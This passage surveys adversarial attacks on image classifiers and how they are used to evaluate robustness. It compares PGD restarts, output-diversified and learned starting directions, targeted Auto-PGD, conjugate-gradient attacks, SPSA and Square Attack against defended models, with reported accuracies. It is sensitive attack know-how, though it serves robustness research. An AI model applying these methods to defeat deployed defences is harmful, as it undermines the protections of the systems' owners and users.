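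Real images differ widely in p. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on each of 16 MNIST images, using the network with clean logit pairing, and drew a histogram of the final losses for each image. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), about 2.3, on every histogram. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, so a loss above the mark means that this probability is below 10%. Some wrong label must then have a higher probability, because the probabilities of the ten labels sum to 100%. For some images, only runs with a good starting point exceeded the marked loss.

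The results for logit squeezing on MNIST lead to the same conclusion. One tuned run fooled the network on 61% of images, but 5% were still correctly labelled after 10,000 runs. If each run had a 61% chance of fooling the network on every image, less than 1% would have been correctly labelled after five runs. The chance must therefore have been high for many images and tiny or zero for others.

If p is the chance that a single run fools the network on a given image, the expected robust accuracy after r runs is the average of (1 − p)ʳ over all images. Returns diminish because the first few runs fool the network on the images with a high p, and the images that remain are increasingly the difficult ones. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 300 have p = 0.5, 100 have p = 0.01, 100 have p = 0.0001, and 500 have p = 0.

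| Runs per image | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.9% |
| 10 | 69.1% |
| 100 | 63.6% |
| 1,000 | 59.0% |
| 10,000 | 53.7% |

Going from 10 to 100 runs fools the network on 55 more images. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 fools it on 54 more, but takes a hundred times as many extra runs. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 because ten further runs changed nothing would still measure an accuracy nine points above the 50% that unlimited restarts would reach. Choosing starting points better than uniform noise does can raise p and make the curve fall sooner. If p is zero even though adversarial examples exist, restarts cannot help.

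### More steps or more starts?

An attacker with a fixed number of gradient computations can use them for longer runs or for more runs. Longer runs stop helping once PGD begins to repeat itself. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that this happens often when the step size is fixed. In the simplest cycle, PGD alternates between two points. At one, on the edge of the box, the gradient raises some pixel values, and at the other it lowers them again, possibly because the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the box. Ordinary PGD chooses each step using only its current position, so once it returns to an earlier position, it repeats the same path forever.

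Doldo and colleagues started PGD from the original image and took steps of ε/4, which limits each pixel's change to nine possible values, except where the change is clipped at black or white. These values can still combine in so many ways across an image that an early cycle isn't guaranteed. Yet on four of the seven robust CIFAR models they tested, half of the images that PGD failed on had entered a cycle within 40 steps. On two others, most such images had not entered one after 1,000 steps. When PGD succeeded, it usually needed only two or three steps.

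Doldo and colleagues then used the saved steps for restarts. Whenever PGD entered a cycle, they restarted it from a new random point, up to a total of 500 steps per image. This allows roughly a dozen starts on the four models with early cycles. Robust accuracy fell by 0.25 to 0.34 points on those models and by 0.10 on a fifth. It did not fall on the last two, as expected, because PGD rarely cycles on them and so rarely restarts. Continuing a run that has begun to cycle wastes computing time, but restarting it strengthened the attack only slightly on these models.

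*MemLoss*, a variant of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from earlier epochs, offers a comparison at equal cost. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, attacked one of their CIFAR-10 models with longer runs and with more runs:

| Gradient computations per image | One long run | Several runs of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.23% | 52.23% |
| 200 | 52.13% | 51.94% |
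| 400 | – | 51.86% |
| 500 | 52.10% | – |
| 800 | – | 51.82% |
| 1,000 | 52.10% | – |

Compared with a single run of 40 steps, five runs of 40 steps lowered accuracy by a further 0.29 points, while one run of 200 steps lowered it by 0.10. The gains from more runs then shrank quickly. On a test set of 10,000 images, the first four extra runs fooled the classifier on 29 more images, the next five on 8 and the next ten on 4.

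Mahdi and colleagues took the small changes as a sign that the attack was near its limit and that the model was not masking its gradients. The first conclusion is doubtful, because AutoAttack left a MemLoss model with 48.87% accuracy, about three points below the lowest figure in the table. That model's training settings were somewhat different, so the comparison is rough, but small changes show only that more of the same attack will not achieve much.

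For other models, the number of steps matters far more. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder and attacked it with a small ℓ2 budget. Every test combined five runs at each of two step sizes, and only the number of steps changed. ViT-B/16, a widely used encoder, kept 60.1% of its initially correct labels with ten steps but only 8.4% with 200. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 percentage points from the same increase in steps.

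The ten-step scores did not predict which encoders these would be. The rank correlation between an encoder's ten-step score and its later loss was −0.006, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Another measurement from the same ten-step test did identify most of them. It compared how much PGD and a single gradient step each reduced the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. The team divided the difference between the two reductions by the reduction that the gradient at the original image predicts, and an encoder's median value had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss. Ten steps on the fragile encoders were too few for most starts to succeed, so p in the formula was too small for ten runs to make up for it. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a few hundred short runs would have done as well as ten long ones. The longer attack raised the computing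 time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

None of these 42 encoders had adversarial training. When the team tested four robust encoders under the same small budget, increasing the steps from 10 to 200 did not lower their scores.

### How much restarts reveal about robust models

A dozen or twenty restarts may be too few to find adversarial examples for the images that are hardest to attack. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a downsampled version of ImageNet, then on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% against PGD with 20 steps and 57.2% against 100 steps without restarts. Marius Mosbach then attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

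That second attack covered only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so chance could move the result by about three points in either direction. The real effect of the restarts could be anywhere from one to seven points, but it was probably larger than the effect of extra steps. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that testing with restarts was not yet standard practice. Their model kept a lead of 7.1 points over ordinary adversarial training, although they had tested ordinary adversarial training with the weaker attack.

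During adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues used a random start for each image but saw no benefit in repeating the attack within a batch, because the image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

A stronger attack can leave a comparison between models unchanged. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) compared standard image transformers with a variant that subtracts one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant parts of the input. The paper reported average success rates over several PGD runs, then repeated the attack with three random starts per image. The success rates rose, but the variant remained at least as vulnerable as the standard design on all four datasets.

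Some rise in the success rate was inevitable if an image counted as a success once any of the three runs succeeded. An image that a single run breaks with probability p = 0.5 counts as 0.5 in an average over single runs but 0.875 in a best-of-three score. The models in this check also had no adversarial training, and three starts would probably not expose an image with p = 0.001. In the 2018 MNIST tests, 10,000 restarts reversed the ranking of two defended networks. Accuracy under attack fell from 93.8% to 85.7% for the network that combined adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing, and from 92.7% to 88.0% for the one with adversarial training alone.

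## Are there better ways to vary an attack than random pixel noise?

Restarting from uniform noise changes the pixels a great deal but barely changes the loss. Most runs therefore begin with almost the same class scores, and many pursue the same wrong label. To raise the chance of success per run, an attacker can vary something that has more effect on the model's output, such as the class scores at the starting point, the step size or the target label, which can be varied without random numbers.

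### Random directions in score space

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, draw the random direction in the space of class scores and use the gradient to turn it into a change of pixels. In their method, output-diversified initialisation, each restart goes as follows:

1. Pick a random point in the box, as PGD does.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class.
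3. Compute the gradient, with respect to the image, of the weighted sum of the class scores.
4. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the result to the box.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 once with the same weights.
6. Run PGD from the point reached.

With w for the weights and f(x) for the scores, steps 3 and 4 are

x ← Π( x + ε · sign(∇(w · f(x))) )

Suppose the weights are 0.9 for dog, −0.2 for cat and −0.7 for ship. The first steps then push the dog score up and the ship score down, and the next restart may do the opposite. The method doesn't use the correct label, so some draws raise that label's score and give PGD a worse start than noise would. Tashiro and colleagues found that the first restart was sometimes weaker than one from uniform noise. With more restarts, at least one direction was usually useful.

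To measure the variety, they generated ten starting points for each of 100 images on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The mean distance between the score vectors was 6.41, compared with 0.38 for uniform noise and 0.43 for two ordinary PGD steps from random starts. Gradient steps alone don't spread the scores, because PGD pushes them all in much the same direction.

The attack gains were smaller than that 17-fold difference might suggest. Tashiro and colleagues gave both methods 20 restarts and deducted the two extra steps from PGD's allotment, so both used the same amount of computation.

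| Adversarially trained network | Steps per run | Accuracy, uniform starts | Accuracy, output-diversified starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

They suspect that the method helps more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because the networks trained on those datasets are less linear, which weakens the link between variety in pixels and variety in scores.

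On six other CIFAR-10 defences, running the attack from 20 uniform random starts instead of once lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing the uniform starts with output-diversified ones lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points and changed the ranking of the defences. The largest drop, from 56.49% to 39.52%, was on a model that had looked fairly robust under the uniform starts.

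### Learning which directions work

If some directions in score space work better than others, an attack could learn them. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran output-diversified attacks with 50 restarts on 11 defended models and averaged the weights from the successful runs. The averages were not zero, and their signs depended on the model. On some models, successful runs tended to begin by lowering the correct label's score and raising the eventual wrong label's, as expected, but on others they began by raising the correct label's score. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in those cases, and a start that leads away from a misleading region could well produce this pattern.

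Adaptive Auto Attack draws all directions at random in the first restart and records the ones that led to an adversarial example. For each label, it adds up the recorded weights and keeps only the sign of the sum. Later restarts use these signs to choose where to start on the harder images. The attack draws the correct label's weight from −0.5 to 0.1 if the learned sign is negative, or from −0.1 to 0.5 if it is positive. One other label, chosen at random, gets a weight of 0.8 with its learned sign, and the rest stay fully random.

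At each restart, the attack also drops the images with the lowest loss. It drops a larger share each time and runs longer on the images that remain. Dropped images count as correctly classified, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robustness.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared random, learned and reversed starting directions, with 150 steps per image for each. On seven of the 11 models, learned directions beat random ones by no more than 0.18 points. On the other four, whose robustness ordinary PGD greatly overestimated, the advantage was 0.39 to 2.51 points. On one of these four, Interpolation, accuracy was 40.01% with learned directions, 42.52% with random ones and 55.47% with reversed ones. Poor starting directions can apparently weaken an attack much more than learned ones improve it.

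Another of their experiments compares several kinds of variation at 500 steps per image. The columns are four defended CIFAR-10 models:

| How the attack varies | RLPE | Self-adaptive | OAAT | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform pixel noise | 60.65% | 54.29% | 51.5% | 52.98% |
| Three target classes | 60.51% | 54.08% | 51.59% | 50.92% |
| Random score directions | 59.74% | 53.49% | 51.13% | 38.56% |
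| Learned score directions | 59.65% | 53.34% | 51.09% | 37.92% |
| Learned directions, hard images dropped | 59.51% | 53.26% | 51.00% | 36.75% |

Most of the improvement comes from moving the randomness out of pixel space. Learning the directions adds about 0.1 points on the first three models, and dropping hard images adds about as much again. On every one of nearly 50 models, the full attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. It needs fewer passes partly because it drops hard images, so the reduction isn't due to the learned directions alone.

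### Random steps within a run

An attacker can also randomise the steps instead of the starting point. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) multiplies each entry of PGD's signed step by its own random number, drawn afresh at every step from between 0 and 2a. The average step is a, as in PGD with a fixed step of a, but pixels move by different amounts. This makes the attack very unlikely to get stuck in a cycle, as PGD can with fixed steps.

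Their tests used the two robust networks that Mądry and colleagues released, with equal numbers of steps:

| Network | Steps | Accuracy, fixed steps | Accuracy, random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the advantage of random step sizes falls from 1.12 points at 20 steps to 0.09 at 100. Chiang and colleagues argue that the gap widens with more steps, based on a separate plot averaged over eight trials, but that seems inconsistent with these numbers. They also found that PGD improved when they tuned its fixed step, so some of the gain at 20 steps comes from comparing against a poor default. The MNIST result is more convincing because 40-step attacks with random step sizes beat fixed-step attacks at every step size they tried.

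Random step sizes have a limit built in. They never reverse a pixel's direction, and a pixel whose gradient is zero still doesn't move. Adding noise to the position itself removes both restrictions. Langevin sampling, a statistical method for drawing points from a distribution, does this at every step:

x ← Π( x + α∇L + √(2αT) · ξ )

ξ is fresh normal noise for each pixel value, and the "temperature" T sets how much of it there is. With small steps and a very long run, the search visits each point in the box with a probability density proportional to exp(L/T). It spends most of its time where the loss is high, but it can also cross a dip that would stop ordinary PGD.

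Like the random step in R+FGSM, this noise should help where the loss surface has flat patches or kinks and hurt where it is nearly linear. If the noise added to PGD's signed steps has a standard deviation equal to the step size, about 16% of pixel values move the wrong way at each step. Noise also pushes values back from the edges of the box, where a linear loss is highest, so a sensible attack would reduce the noise towards the end of the run. Crossing a deep dip takes exponentially longer as T falls, and a few hundred steps may not be enough. These are predictions from the formula. Chiang and colleagues tested random step sizes, not added noise, so their results are not evidence for or against them.

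### Aiming at different labels

Random score directions work by sending runs towards different labels, and an attacker can also do this by targeting each label in turn. Croce and Hein (2020) tested this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. One variant ran five times from random starts and accepted any wrong label. The other ran once for each of the nine wrong labels that scored highest on the original image.

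The nine targets gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases outside MNIST. On the 24 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the median gap was 2.75 points, and it exceeded 11 points on three of them. Targets also did better in 29 of 32 cases in a similar comparison for FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change.

The attacks used unequal amounts of computation, since nine runs of 100 steps took 900 gradient computations and five took 500. That probably explains little of the gap. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) ran Auto-PGD on 64 robust models and found that using five runs instead of one raised its success rate by at most 0.94 points. They used a different loss, but four more restarts would be unlikely to add much.

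On MNIST, by contrast, random restarts did better on six of the nine models, by up to 1.41 points, and tied on one. The box of allowed perturbations is very wide for MNIST, and restarts had already made an unusually large difference there in the logit pairing tests, so the starting point may matter more than the choice of label.

In Croce and Hein's study, AutoAttack also nearly tied with an attack that used a very large number of restarts. AutoAttack left one CIFAR-10 model with 52.84% accuracy. The model's developers had already reduced it to 52.81%, a difference of three images in 10,000, using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Their attack required 36,000 gradient computations per image, many times as many as AutoAttack. It may not be a clean example of random restarts, however, because Chiang and colleagues describe the attack in the developers' paper as aiming at each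 wrong class in turn. The 180 runs therefore probably varied the target as well.

CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels, so nine targets cover them all. ImageNet has 999, and the nine with the highest scores aren't always the easiest to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank labels by the estimated distance to the point where they would overtake the correct one:

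(score of correct label − score of target) / ‖difference between their gradients‖

This would be the exact Euclidean distance if the model were linear. In an invented example, the correct label has a score of 10. Target A has a score of 8 and a gradient difference of length 1, so its distance is 2. Target B has a score of 5 and a gradient difference of length 4, so its distance is 1.25. The attack should try B first, even though A has the higher score.

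Melamed and colleagues compute this distance for the 100 highest-scoring labels and run Auto-PGD with the nearest nine as targets. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, the attack fooled the network on every image that AutoAttack did and on some others. For one ImageNet photograph, the label that worked had only the 52nd-highest score. The method chooses its targets without randomness and takes 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for a complete run of AutoAttack.

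Random score directions sometimes work better than directions towards particular wrong classes. When Tashiro and colleagues replaced the former with the latter, PGD became very slightly stronger, with accuracy falling from 44.45% to 44.33% on CIFAR-10. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the Euclidean length of the change, did worse. On ImageNet it needed an average length of 2.30 from target-class starts, compared with 1.58 from random noise and 1.32 from random score directions. They think target-class starts help PGD because they already carry out part of the attack. In the 500-step comparison by Liu and colleagues, using three target classes also did much worse than random score directions on Feature Scatter, perhaps because three were too few.

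### A deterministic search that changes its mind

Unlike PGD, the conjugate gradient method, a standard technique in numerical optimisation, combines the current gradient gₖ with the direction of the previous step, sₖ₋₁:

sₖ = gₖ + βₖ · sₖ₋₁

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(sₖ) )

The coefficient βₖ depends on how the gradient has changed since the last step. It can be negative, in which case the attack moves partly against its previous direction. Yamamura and colleagues built an attack that combines this rule with Auto-PGD's schedule for the step size η. The attack's first run starts at the centre of the box and uses no random numbers.

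One such run of 100 steps did at least as well as five Auto-PGD runs of the same length on about three-quarters of the 64 models. With five runs each, the conjugate-gradient attack did better on 63. The margin was usually less than one percentage point, but on one CIFAR-10 model it fooled the network on 55.77% of images, compared with 49.67% for Auto-PGD. When Yamamura and colleagues repeated the test on that model without negative values of β, its success rate fell to 50.68%, so the reversals seem to matter.

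They also recorded which wrong label had the highest score at each step. On CIFAR-10, that label changed at least once for 42.47% of images under the conjugate-gradient attack and for 1.36% under Auto-PGD. The two attacks ended on different labels for 96.14% of the images that only the conjugate-gradient attack broke, and for 6.18% of the images that both broke. This is a correlation, but it agrees well with the results for target classes. It suggests that random pixel noise adds so little on these models because Auto-PGD almost never leaves the wrong label it starts with.

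The conjugate-gradient attack loses very little effectiveness without random restarts. Yamamura and colleagues compared a single deterministic run of 500 steps with five runs of 100 steps, four of them from random starts. Of the 42 CIFAR-10 models, each approach did better on 20, and they tied on two. Of the 22 CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, the restarts did better on 19. The two approaches differed by less than 0.2 points on all but two of the 64 models, and the largest difference, 0.45 points, favoured restarts.

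Two years later, the same group (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) reported in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that β sometimes reached about 500, which left the new gradient with little influence and made the attack repeat its last direction. Their new version recalculates β from normalised gradients when it is too large, and keeps the initial large steps for longer. Averaged over ten robust ImageNet models, accuracy was 56.86% under Auto-PGD, 56.29% under the original conjugate-gradient attack and 56.09% under the new one. Auto-PGD was still the strongest on some defences that combine two networks, so the extra variety doesn't help against every defence.

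### The same model at different costs

Several of these studies attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, which allows a rough comparison of how much computation their attacks used. The margin loss in the table is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The scaled margin loss divides this by another difference between scores.

| Gradient computations per image | Attack | Accuracy |
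|---|---|---|
| 20 | PGD | 47.04% |
| 20 | PGD with random step sizes | 45.92% |
| 100 | PGD | 45.29% |
| 100 | PGD with random step sizes | 45.20% |
| 100 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss, one run | 44.75% |
| 200 | PGD, 10 random starts | 45.21% |
| 400 | PGD, margin loss, 20 random starts | 46.06% |
| 400 | PGD, margin loss, 20 output-diversified starts | 44.45% |
| 500 | Auto-PGD, scaled margin loss, 5 random starts | 46.03% |
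| 900 | Auto-PGD, scaled margin loss, 9 target classes | 44.28% |
| 3,000 | Tuned PGD, 20 output-diversified starts | 44.00% |
| 180,000 | PGD with changing target classes | 44.03% |

The studies used different code, and Chiang and colleagues set the budget at 0.031, slightly below 8/255, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. But a single Auto-PGD run with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did better than 20 random starts with the margin loss, which took four times as much computation. Output-diversified starts gain 1.6 points over random starts with the same loss, but only 0.3 over that single run. The loss function and the step-size schedule can matter as much as the way an attack varies its starts. On Feature Scatter, however, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was the weaker attack. It left the model with 64.42% accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests, while an attack that tried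 nine target classes left it with 37.29%.

The better methods now differ by about as much as an evaluator's shortcuts can change the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts AutoAttack's gradient runs from 100 steps to 40 and omits FAB, which puts its reported accuracies about half a point above the public ranking. Many evaluations still get their variety from a fixed list of targets. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, relies on AutoAttack, including its targeted Auto-PGD, and attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to the diversity of its attacks.

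### Varied directions without the target's gradients

Score directions require gradients, but an attacker who lacks the target's gradients can use a surrogate's instead. Tashiro and colleagues did this with SimBA, an attack that tries a random direction, checks the target's scores and keeps the change if it helps. On an undefended ImageNet network, directions from four surrogates cut the average number of queries from 909 to 242.

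Against a robust network, the method helped or hurt depending on the surrogate. SimBA with its usual random directions succeeded on 89% of images, with 2,824 queries on average. Directions from a standard surrogate lowered the success rate to 80% and raised the average to 4,337 queries. With an adversarially trained surrogate, the attack succeeded on 98% of images and needed only 1,066 queries. Using both surrogates together worked nearly as well, with 1,304 queries, so an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can use both.

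*GuidedRay* (2026) applies the idea to attacks where the attacker sees only the model's top label. To produce a chosen label, such an attack must first find a direction in which changing the image produces that label, however large the change. GuidedRay uses images of the target class to propose these directions. Its candidates were more varied than those of RayS, the attack it builds on, and it found a starting direction more often and with fewer queries when both were limited to 10,000 queries.

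## Can random search break a defence without using gradients?

Most of the attacks so far follow gradients and use random numbers only to decide where to start or which labels to target. An attacker can also search without gradients by changing the image at random, checking the model's scores and keeping the change if it helps. This requires only black-box access, and misleading gradients cannot affect the search because it never computes them. However, each query yields very little information.

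### Estimating a gradient with SPSA

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, is a 1992 method for optimising noisy functions. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack on image classifiers. The attack tries to lower f, the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label, until it turns negative. At each step the attack

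1. draws n random directions v₁ to vₙ, each with +1 or −1 for every pixel value,
2. queries the model a short distance δ along each direction and the same distance the opposite way,
3. estimates the gradient from the differences, and
4. moves the image against the estimate and clips the result to the box.

The estimate in step 3 is

g = (1/n) · Σ [ f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ) ] / (2δ) · vᵢ

Each direction takes two queries, whatever the image size. Changing one pixel value at a time would take two queries per value, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, which comes to 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. But an estimate from one direction is very noisy. If the lead is linear in the pixels and all 3,072 gradient entries are equally large, the error in each estimated entry is about 55 times as large as the entry itself. Averaging over n directions divides the error by √n,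 so it takes about 3,000 directions to make the error as small as the entry.

SPSA can do better than the true gradient because the gradient describes only the effect of infinitely small changes to the image. If a defence rounds the pixel values, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but two queries that are far enough apart are rounded to different values and give different scores.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, a random search that needs no gradients from the network, to attack two defences. The first applies JPEG compression to each image before the network classifies it. An ImageNet network with this defence kept 15% accuracy (ε = 2/255) against adversarial examples computed on the undefended network. SPSA queried the compression and the network together and reduced accuracy to 0%. The second defence, PixelDefend, uses an image-generating model to clean each image. SPSA reduced its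 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10% (ε = 8/255).

Where the gradients were reliable, SPSA added almost nothing to PGD. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap for another adversarially trained model, 64.9% against 61.1%. That test used a batch of 8,192 directions at each of 40 steps, or as many as 655,360 queries per image.

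### How Square Attack works

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient estimate altogether. Their attack also lowers the correct label's lead, but it does so by trial and error:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, toss a coin for each of the three colours and raise or lower that colour by the full ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position.
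3. Toss a coin for each colour again. Move all of that colour's values in the square to the top of their permitted range, or all of them to the bottom.
4. Query the model. Keep the new square if the correct label's lead has fallen, and otherwise restore the old values.
5. Go back to step 2, until the model mislabels the image or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In the ImageNet tests, the first squares each cover 5% of the image, and the attack halves that share eight times over 10,000 queries. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, the side length falls from 50 pixels to 35 after ten queries, to 18 after 200 and to 3 by the end. The attack makes coarse changes with large squares early on and refines them with smaller ones, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size.

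Step 4 distinguishes this search from unguided noise, which is a weak attack. Suppose again that the lead is linear with 3,072 equally large gradient entries, and simplify the search so that each query tries moving one random value in a random direction. At the start, half of the values are shifted in the right direction by chance. After 10,000 queries about 90% are, which gives 80% of the effect of a perfectly aligned gradient step, compared with about 9% for the best of a million unguided draws.

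Squares suit convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A uniform patch changes a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter, and a square has room for more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Sixteen pixels arranged as a 4 × 4 square hold four positions of a 3 × 3 filter, for example, and a 2 × 8 strip holds none. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the benefit on 1,000 ImageNet images and an undefended network, with ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1:

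| Shape of each change | Coin tosses | Start | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per value | stripes | 401 |
| Scattered pixels | one per colour | stripes | 339 |
| Square | one per value | stripes | 153 |
| Rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 |
| Square | one per colour | random noise | 91 |
| Square | one per colour | stripes | 73 |

Every version eventually fooled the network on all the images, so the design affected only the speed. On VGG-16, another undefended network, the median number of queries was one, so the random stripes fooled it on at least half of the images without any search. Noise with the right structure can be much stronger than independent noise on each pixel, at least at this budget, about three times the usual one for ImageNet.

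### Where random search wins and where it lags

Square Attack only checks whether the correct class's lead over the next-highest class went up or down. A defence can stretch or compress that lead without changing any decision in the search, as long as a smaller true lead still gives a smaller reported one. Each square also changes pixel values by up to 2ε, which is far enough to step over small bumps in the loss that would trap a gradient attack.

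Random search helped on the networks with logit penalties, where PGD had needed many restarts. One run of Square Attack with at most 20,000 queries reduced the MNIST network with logit squeezing to 2.6% accuracy, compared with 5.0% after all of PGD's restarts. On the network with clean logit pairing, Square Attack was slightly weaker than PGD, leaving 6.1% accuracy compared with 4.1%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose weakness to changes of limited Euclidean length had been hard to find using gradients. With the length limited to 2.5, accuracy was 69.2% under one run of PGD, 36.0% under 100 runs and 2.4% under one run of Square Attack. Avoiding gradients was not enough by itself. SignHunter, another black-box attack, left accuracy at 94.9% because it tries only the corners of a small box inside the permitted region.

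AutoAttack includes Square Attack, with a single run of 5,000 queries, as its only component that uses no gradients. In their 2020 tests, Croce and Hein reported each component's result separately. These are some of the robust accuracies:

| Model | Clean images | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, nine targets | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, k-winners | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% |
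| CIFAR-10, vanishing gradients | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% |

The k-winners model, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output nearby. FAB did not fool this model on any additional images. Square Attack did better than any gradient attack. All four attacks together still left accuracy at 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that the model's developers had reported.

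In the second row, the model's scores are so large that the computer rounds most entries of the cross-entropy gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found that dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. Square Attack was unaffected by the rounding and exposed most of the weakness, but gradient attacks with a better loss function exposed more. When a gradient is broken, repairing it may therefore work better than switching to random search.

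On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine models and tied on the ninth. On those eight, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points more than the best gradient attack did. As with random restarts, the very wide MNIST budget may be part of the reason.

Random search does worse than gradient attacks, however, against ordinary adversarial training on colour photographs. Square Attack trailed the best gradient attack by at least six percentage points on every CIFAR-10 model in the study except k-winners, and by 19 on the ImageNet model. These models mostly have informative gradients, and a single gradient shows how each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image affects the loss, while a query to Square Attack shows only whether one square helped. A few defences hindered random search more than they hindered gradient attacks. One CIFAR-10 model kept 71.43% accuracy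 under Square Attack but 0.53% under Auto-PGD with nine targets.

### Noise that spoils the comparison

Because the search depends on comparing two scores, a defender can attack the comparison. If the model adds a little noise to each answer, the search will sometimes keep a change that did harm or discard one that helped. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, put the noise in the network's hidden layers, with a fresh draw for each query. They showed that the chance of a wrong decision grows with the ratio

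r = 2ν‖∇ₕL‖² / (μ‖∇ₓL‖²)

Here ν is the variance of the defender's noise and μ that of the attacker's random step. The two gradients measure how strongly the lead L changes with the hidden layer h and the image x. The numerator is the variance that the noise adds to the comparison, with a factor of 2 because both answers are noisy, and the denominator is the variance of the step's real effect. If the lead is linear near the image, the chance of a wrong decision is arctan(√r)/π. This is 25% when the two variances are equal and approaches 50% as the noise grows.

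The attacker can reply by sending each candidate image k times and averaging the answers, which divides r by k. The cost is that a fixed number of queries now covers fewer candidates. For r = 9 and 10,000 queries, the formula gives:

| Queries per candidate | Wrong decisions | Candidates tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 24% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 9% | 100 |

More averaging does not always help. The 10,000 unreliable decisions include about 2,000 more right ones than wrong ones, compared with a surplus of only about 80 for the 100 reliable decisions. Late in a search, however, few candidates are real improvements, and an attack that keeps accepting harmful changes undoes its progress.

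Noise causes a further problem for a search like Square Attack, which compares each candidate with the lowest lead it has recorded so far. One unusually low reading can make it reject every later candidate, including much better ones. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes a defence that should produce many such readings. For each query, it multiplies all the scores by one random factor, drawn from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy on ordinary images stays the same, but the reported lead varies greatly.

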